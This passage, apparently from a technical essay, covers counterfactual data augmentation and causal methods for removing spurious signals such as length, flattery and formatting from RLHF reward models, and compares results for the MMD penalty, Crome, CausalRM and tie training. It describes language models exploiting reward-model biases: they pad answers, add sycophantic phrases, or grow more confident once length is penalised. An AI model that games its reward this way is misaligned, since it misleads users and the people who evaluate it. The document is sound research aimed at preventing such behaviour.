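People can write the alternative versions, though most datasets made this way change the label and keep everything else the same. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked online workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews without unnecessary changes. A negative review of a horror film becomes a positive one, so genre no longer predicts sentiment when the original and rewritten reviews are combined.

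A small neural network trained on the original reviews scored 79.3% on other original reviews and 55.7% on revised ones. When trained on both kinds, it scored 81.7% on original reviews and 92.0% on revised ones. BERT trained only on original reviews lost much less accuracy on revised ones. Kaushik and colleagues also had workers edit sentence pairs like those in MNLI. The project cost about $10,800, and revising a review took roughly five minutes. When two people edited the same review, the places they changed overlapped by only about a quarter, so there is no single minimal edit for a machine to imitate.

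Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested whether the sentence pairs helped on text from other sources. They compared RoBERTa trained on 8,300 pairs (1,700 originals and their edits) with RoBERTa trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs. The edited data did no better. Adding the edits to the 1,700 originals did help, but so would adding the same number of ordinary pairs.

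In one test, the researchers added "and false is not true" to sentences, which leaves the correct answer unchanged. The model trained with edits did worse on this test than the one trained on the 1,700 originals alone. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits, which were meant to remove shortcuts, strengthened an existing association between negation and contradiction. The edited data also had less varied wording, with 42,500 distinct four-word sequences compared to 60,200 in the ordinary data.

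The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. The 92.0% was measured on reviews that people revised in the same way as the training data, so it shows that the network learned to notice such revisions. Huang and colleagues tested on text from new sources and controlled for the amount of data, which is closer to what a developer needs to know. But their result covers only sentiment, which may be easier to edit cleanly than other attributes.

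Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization Capability of Language Models*, offer another explanation, which is that models trained on such edits rely only on the features the editors changed and ignore other legitimate evidence. If editors always replace "boring" with "gripping", a model may overlook a complaint about the acting. *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) reports gains of 1.0% to 5.9% from adding two training constraints that address this.

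Automatic edits can work about as well as human ones. Wang and Culotta report that automatically generated antonyms for about 50 words that a person had picked gave accuracy comparable to that from 1,700 human revisions. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) let a language model make larger and more natural changes, and in some settings the resulting data beat human-written data for sentiment.

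Rewriting Dr Ames's note in Dr Boyd's style should not cause the problem that Fan and colleagues describe. The label stays the same, so the classifier learns to ignore what the editor changed instead of relying on it. But accidental changes cause a different problem, because the classifier learns to ignore those too. If the editor regularly drops the three pillows from notes about heart failure, the classifier learns that the pillows don't matter.

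## Reward models for language models: causal graphs in the training of large models

Developers also use rewritten text in training chatbots, to correct the *reward model*, a network that scores a language model's answers. They then train the language model to get high scores, so it learns to produce any trait that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

### How a mild preference becomes a habit

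People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Here r is the reward. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance and a gap of 1 means 73%. Training the reward model minimizes the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to earn high rewards, minus β times a measure of how far it has moved from its starting point. The ideal solution gives each answer a probability proportional to

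(starting probability) × exp(reward/β).

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier research on open preference datasets, in which people chose the longer answer in 56–63% of pairs. Suppose the figure is 60% and a reward model can tell two answers apart only by their length. It will give the longer one a bonus of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the language model was initially equally likely to write either answer and β is 0.1, the ideal solution makes the longer one 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58 times as likely as the shorter one. Real training usually stops well before that point but pushes in the same direction.

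People do prefer longer answers. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length had the strongest association with people's ratings of any feature measured, after accounting for the prompt and the model that wrote the answer. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher, compared with 1.93 points for the same increase in lists and headings. The association with length was stronger for longer prompts, which would make sense if length is partly a proxy for content, since longer prompts often ask for more.

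*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) identifies two ways in which an irrelevant trait, such as length, gains weight. Chosen answers may have more of it on average, or it may correlate with real quality. Both are properties of the data source, so collecting more pairs from the same source would not help. However, the two effects would cancel and length would get no weight if people judged only content, exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula describes, and the model could measure that content perfectly. The model therefore learns the shortcut only if people respond to length itself or if it can measure length more easily than content.

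### Where in training a graph can go

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in a large collection of documents. Each word is the label in turn, so there is no single Y to put in a graph, and there is no list of nuisance factors either. Flattery is a shortcut for someone judging an answer, but the model has to predict it in the middle of a flattering letter.

Preference data suit a graph much better. Each pair has one label, each answer gets one score, and people already have a short list of suspect traits. Software can easily count words and headings, so some of the auxiliary labels that were missing for X-rays are easy to get here. The direction of the main arrow is also fairly clear, because people read an answer before they judge it, so the task is causal, as it is with helpfulness votes.

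A developer can also apply causal knowledge later, during reinforcement learning. Demir and colleagues did this with prompts that differ only in race or gender, and they worked with experts in the relevant fields to develop a policy for when the difference should matter.

### Making the reward independent of a listed factor

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (January 2025) starts from a graph in which the human label depends on the true reward and also directly on a nuisance factor Z, such as length. That means people choose long answers partly because they are long, and the reward model should not copy this preference.

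As in the reviews with confounding, an invariant reward must then be independent of Z across all answers, so the paper sorts answers into bins by Z and minimizes

preference loss + λ · Σ MMD(rewards in bin m, rewards in bin m′),

where MMD is the distance used earlier for reviews and birds, summed over every pair of bins. The paper also tests a version that applies the penalty separately to chosen and rejected answers. The graph does not support this version, because the label is a collider between Z and the true reward.

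In the clearest test, the user asks a question and suggests an answer. The researchers added "Yes, you are right." to the chosen response in 80% of training pairs and to the rejected one in the other 20%. They then trained Llama-3 8B, a 2024 model, with each reward model and sampled 50 responses to every test prompt. The measure of flattery was 92.7% with the ordinary reward model, 62.6% with the penalty across all answers, and 19.8% with the separate penalties. The paper defines this measure inconsistently, sometimes as the share of prompts for which any response contained the phrase and sometimes as the share for which all did. The user's suggestion is correct, so the test measures a verbal habit more than a willingness to endorse mistakes.

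The version that the graph did not support performed much better, probably because of how the researchers built the data. They added the phrase after they knew which response was chosen, so the label caused the nuisance factor, and the paper's graph was wrong for this experiment. Kaur and colleagues showed with coloured digits that when the label causes the nuisance factor, the constraint should apply within each label.

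Another experiment is harder to explain. The models trained on data in which every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as food, and then had to classify reviews as positive or negative. The table gives accuracy on reviews that mention the concept, averaged over three concepts for each dataset.

| Reward model | Yelp | IMDB | Amazon shoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.1% | 73.9% | 67.0% |
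| Penalty across all answers | 97.7% | 88.0% | 65.3% |
| Separate penalties for chosen and rejected | 98.6% | 57.6% | 82.4% |

The researchers filtered all three datasets the same way, so the same graph should apply to each. Yet the penalty across all answers was much better on film reviews and much worse on shoe reviews. Either penalty can clearly help, but the researchers could not tell from the graph which one to use.

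### Teaching the model what should matter

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, list what should affect the reward instead of what should not. In the graph behind their method, Crome, the true reward depends on the question and on a few causal attributes of the answer, such as factuality and relevance. All other attributes are spurious, and nobody has to name them. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, names the causal attributes and writes new answers for three kinds of training pair:

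- **Improved pairs** set a weak answer against a version that is better in one attribute, which should win.
- **Degraded pairs** set a good answer against a version that is worse in one attribute, which should lose.
- **Tied pairs** put two answers under an unrelated question. Two explanations of how to boil an egg are equally useless to someone asking about tax, however long or well formatted they are.

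For a tie with reward gap d, the loss is −½[log σ(d) + log σ(−d)], which is lowest when d is zero. Crome keeps a new pair only if an ordinary reward model predicts its label incorrectly or with low confidence.

The researchers trained on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and tested on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model ranks the better of two answers first. RRM, an earlier method, also adds artificial comparisons, but without changing particular attributes. These results are for Gemma-2-9B.

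| Reward model | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.1% | 97.3% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 91.2% |
| RRM | 83.5% | 97.2% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 94.4% |
| Crome | 85.5% | 96.3% | 65.8% | 84.1% | 95.7% |

Crome had the best average for all three base models, each tested in two designs. Most of its lead over RRM came from safety and reasoning. It scored lower than RRM on ordinary chat in five of the six comparisons and on hard chat in three. Some of the gain may therefore come from Gemini's knowledge of what a safe or correct answer looks like rather than from removing shortcuts.

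reWordBench is a more direct test of shortcuts, because it changes the wording or adds irrelevant text without changing what an answer means. In the design that compares two answers directly, Crome beat RRM on 21 of 23 such changes. It also helped to choose answers. When Gemma wrote 32 answers per prompt and each reward model picked its favourite, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice 45% of the time and RRM's 22%, with ties in the rest.

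A network could get around the tied pairs by learning to recognise an irrelevant question and give every answer to it the same score, while still rewarding length everywhere else. Crome's results on reWordBench suggest that this did not happen much. Versions of Crome with tied pairs were also more robust than a version with only improved and degraded answers.

### Splitting the representation in two

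*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents CausalRM, a method that turns the network's internal representation of an answer into a causal part of 128 numbers and a non-causal part of 512. Nobody lists what each part should contain. The graph has an arrow from each part to the *predicted* reward, and the method removes the arrow that starts at the non-causal part.

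The reward uses only the causal part, and a penalty limits how much information that part can carry. A second network is trained to predict people's choices from the non-causal part, while the encoder is trained to make those predictions fail. A third network reconstructs the original representation from both parts, which stops the encoder from discarding information.

It is not obvious why this should remove a shortcut. If length predicts people's choices, the second network can use it, so the encoder should move length out of the non-causal part. The reward also benefits from having length in the causal part. Only the limit on information discourages this, and that limit also applies to real signs of quality. Yang and colleagues prove that the causal part is identifiable under conditions on how the data vary, but ordinary preference data may not meet them.

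The method nevertheless did well in the researchers' experiments, which used Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters. These experiments provide the most useful direct comparison, because they also tested the MMD penalty from *Beyond Reward Hacking* and two methods without a graph, ODIN and InfoRM. ODIN gives length its own output, which developers discard before reinforcement learning. InfoRM limits how much information a single representation can hold. The table shows the share of pairs ranked correctly. In the dialogue data, the researchers had planted the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" mostly in chosen answers.

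| Reward model | Told the shortcut? | Mathematics, familiar | Mathematics, new sources | Dialogue with planted phrase, familiar | Dialogue with planted phrase, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 67.9% | 83.0% | 59.2% | 53.9% |
| InfoRM | No | 66.1% | 82.5% | 66.8% | 57.3% |
| ODIN | Yes | 68.8% | 83.2% | 66.7% | 57.5% |
| MMD penalty | Yes | 69.3% | 83.6% | 67.1% | 57.9% |
| CausalRM | No | 70.1% | 85.6% | 70.6% | 61.2% |

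When both methods were given the shortcut, the penalty derived from a graph was only about half a point better than ODIN. CausalRM beat ODIN by more, although its training did not specify what to ignore. Its rewards on mathematics also varied least with length, with a standard deviation across length groups of 0.03, compared with 0.09 for the MMD penalty and 0.12 for ODIN.

The baselines mostly gave *lower* rewards to longer mathematical solutions. A standard length penalty, which is designed for reward models that give higher rewards to long answers, would have made this worse.

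CausalRM kept its advantage when the reward models were used for reinforcement learning. The language model solved 66.9% of familiar problems before this training and 74.0% after training on CausalRM's rewards, compared with 72.5% for GoalRM, the best alternative, and 67.8% for the ordinary reward model. With InfoRM, accuracy fell to 48.0%, apparently because the model often stopped giving its final answer in the required format.

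Yang and colleagues also tested the split by removing parts of the method. Without the second network, accuracy on new mathematics problems fell by 4.1 points and the variation with length rose from 0.03 to 0.13. The second network therefore matters in practice, though the graph does not make clear why.

### Three graphs and one long answer

The three proposals address the same problem, but their graphs make different claims about it.

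| Method | What the nuisance factor affects | What people or models have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| MMD penalty | The human label | The value of the nuisance factor for every answer |
| Crome | Neither the true reward nor anything else named in advance | A list of causal attributes and rewritten answers |
| CausalRM | The predicted reward | The sizes of the two parts |

An arrow from length to the human label means that length affects which answers people prefer. An experiment could test this by showing people padded and unpadded versions of the same answer. An arrow from length to the predicted reward means that length affects the trained reward model's scores, which is a fault in the model. That fault doesn't explain how people formed their preferences, so it can't show whether they were right to prefer a long answer.

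Suppose people prefer longer answers because they contain more information. Content then influences length, an arrow that none of the three graphs explicitly includes. Adding it doesn't change the definition of counterfactual invariance, because padding an answer still shouldn't change its reward. But a good reward is no longer independent of length, so the MMD penalty becomes wrong.

To see how large the error is, suppose there are 50 long and 50 short answers. Forty of the long answers and ten of the short ones are complete, and people always prefer a complete answer to an incomplete one. The 50 complete and 50 incomplete answers can be paired in 2,500 ways.

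| Reward based on | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Completeness | 100% |
| The best score that is independent of length | 82% |
| Length alone, with a coin flip for ties | 80% |

The perfect reward gives a high score to 80% of the long answers and 20% of the short ones, so it incurs the penalty. To avoid the penalty, a reward model has to rank each answer only against others of the same length. A complete answer near the bottom of the long group can then score lower than an incomplete one near the top of the short group. This happens in 450 of the 1,600 pairs of a long complete answer and a short incomplete one. A reward model fully independent of length is barely better than one that judges by length alone.

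Separate penalties for chosen and rejected answers would not count against the perfect reward in this example, because every chosen answer is complete and every rejected one is incomplete. If quality had finer grades, they could also count against a perfect reward, because long chosen answers would tend to be better than short chosen ones.

Crome handles the case more naturally. Completeness can be one of its causal attributes, and its tied pairs only require the reward model to give no credit for length when the content is irrelevant. However, its theoretical guarantee assumes that causal attributes do not influence spurious ones, and Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that such influence is possible. If every improved answer is also longer, the reward model cannot learn from those pairs whether the answer was preferred for the improvement or for its length.

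In CausalRM, length will probably stay in the causal part to the extent that it helps predict preferences. This is useful if length reflects content, but harmful if people simply like long answers.

### Holding the content fixed

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, define length bias more narrowly, as preferring a wrong answer because of verbosity alone rather than responding to length in general. They had a language model expand correct solutions to school mathematics problems from an average of 171 words to 477, then compared both versions with incorrect solutions.

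All five of the tested reward models were biased. An older one favoured the expanded solutions, while several of the best recent ones penalized them, sometimes enough to rank a concise wrong answer above them. The developers of those recent models had curated their training data to remove the bias toward long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

Tie training imposes the narrower requirement directly. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues add to the training data pairs of equally good answers that differ in irrelevant traits, and pick each pair's "winner" by coin flip. The method requires much less than a full causal graph.

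In *Selective Tie Learning* (October 2026), Moya, Matlia and colleagues tested how to choose which ties to use. A tie teaches a model nothing if the model already gives both answers the same reward, so they chose the ties with the largest gap between the two rewards. They trained Llama-3.2-1B to recommend hotels or prefer safe answers, and reversed the shortcuts at test time. On the hotel task, accuracy was 92.1% with 500 selected ties and 74.6% with 500 random ones. On the safety task, where the shortcut was the number of emojis, it was 68.4% and 59.3%, respectively.

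These tests are clean because the researchers could make exact edits, replacing the irrelevant hotel details or deleting the emojis. They leave natural preference data, where such edits are much harder, to future work. In *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the original method, the researchers also agree with a reader that ties are only as good as the judgement behind them. If a careful reviewer can be fooled into calling two answers equal, training on that tie cannot correct the mistake.

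### Remedies without a graph

The simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each word. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reward Bias Substitution* when they trained Llama-3.2-3B with reinforcement learning. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged. With the penalty, training had apparently begun to increase the reward by making answers sound more confident instead of making them longer.

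A fixed penalty per word also assumes that reward rises linearly with length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead trains a small model to estimate the curve. But a better estimate of the association between length and reward doesn't show how much of it comes from content.

RM-Bench shows the trade-off. It includes a short, plain version of each answer, a detailed version, and a detailed version with formatting. The correct answer is more elaborate in Easy comparisons, the two answers match in style in Normal ones, and the incorrect answer is more elaborate in Hard ones. Wang and colleagues estimated how each training pair affects these scores, then reweighted the pairs to make Gemma 2 9B better on Hard and worse on Easy.

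| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% |
| Reweighted using three scores | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% |
| Reweighted using fifteen scores | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% |

With three scores, the method gained 14 points on RM-Bench's Hard set and lost 14 on its Easy set. Style influenced the reward model less, but the model was no better at recognising correct answers when the styles matched. Using separate scores for topics such as code and safety improved the result on RM-Bench but lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points. The method needs no causal graph, although the people who designed RM-Bench decided that style should not count.

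*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also reports that existing length corrections consistently lowered accuracy on Easy comparisons while raising it on Hard ones. Its own method, which adjusts a trained reward model during use, reportedly avoids the loss in accuracy.

Better data may be the strongest alternative to the causal methods. Wang and colleagues describe a project that selected 26 million preference pairs from a pool of 40 million and produced reward models with state-of-the-art robustness to length and formatting on RM-Bench. However, Fein and colleagues found a bias against long answers in the same family of models. None of the three causal methods was trained on data of that size or quality, so it is unclear how much they would add to models that were.

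Ensembles, which combine several reward models, are harder to compare because the three proposals' main experiments do not include them. *Beyond Reward Hacking* cites earlier work in which ensembles reduced the exploitation of reward models but did not eliminate it. If all the models in an ensemble are trained on the same preferences, they are likely to share a bias toward long answers, which averaging will not remove.

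### When a language model fills in the graph

People fixed the shape of Crome's graph by deciding that a few attributes determine the true reward and that everything else is irrelevant. Gemini only named the attributes. The graph is still specified in advance, because nobody inferred from the preference data that factuality counts and formatting does not. But it is not quite hand-specified, because the knowledge of which attributes matter comes from Gemini, whose own training probably involved similar preferences.

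This could be circular. If Gemini makes answers longer to make them more thorough, its improved answers will train the reward model to favor length. Srivastava and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-27B in place of Gemini, and Crome still beat RRM, by 2.6 points on RewardBench and 3.2 on reWordBench. The gains therefore do not depend on using Gemini, but Google made both models, and they may share the same biases.

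A person can still check the list of attributes in a few minutes, unlike a graph with thousands of nodes. Checking whether each rewrite changed only the intended attribute takes far longer, and a rewrite can easily drop a fact, as the clinical notes example showed.

CausalRM is further from a hand-drawn graph. Its two parts are unnamed, and a person supplies only the causal knowledge that some features should not affect the reward. Its results are good evidence that the architecture works, but they only weakly support the claim that specifying a graph helps.

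### Shortcuts nobody listed

The MMD penalty can only protect against factors that somebody has recorded. Crome and CausalRM are meant to protect against unrecorded factors too, and there is some evidence that they do. Crome resisted changes in wording that were not in its training data, and CausalRM resisted a planted phrase that nobody had identified for it. But researchers chose all of those tests because they already suspected the shortcuts.

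Fein and colleagues found that reward models favoured answers in certain positions and answers written in the style of particular language models, two biases that they say nobody had described before. Removing a single direction from the reward model's internal representation reduced the biases for length, confidence and position. This did not work well for flattery or for the style of particular models, which seem to be more deeply mixed with real signs of quality.

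Other tools search for unknown shortcuts. *DynaCF* (2026) rewrites a chosen answer in a neutral format and tone, then checks whether it still scores higher than the rejected one. *RewardExplainer* (2026) trains a model to explain a reward model's preferences, tests the explanations by rewriting answers, and uses any bias it finds to build corrective training data.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a method that removes a bias from one that moves it elsewhere or overcorrects. This holds even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every answer in the set, because reinforcement learning leads the language model to write answers the set does not contain. They also reviewed 30 published remedies and found that none had enough reported evidence to show that it worked.

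They recommend optimizing at least two language models against the corrected reward, then measuring changes in length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness. In CausalRM's mathematics experiments, the researchers did part of this by training a language model on the rewards and checking its final answers, which are either right or wrong. But for an essay or a piece of advice, an evaluator would first have to decide how much of its length was content.
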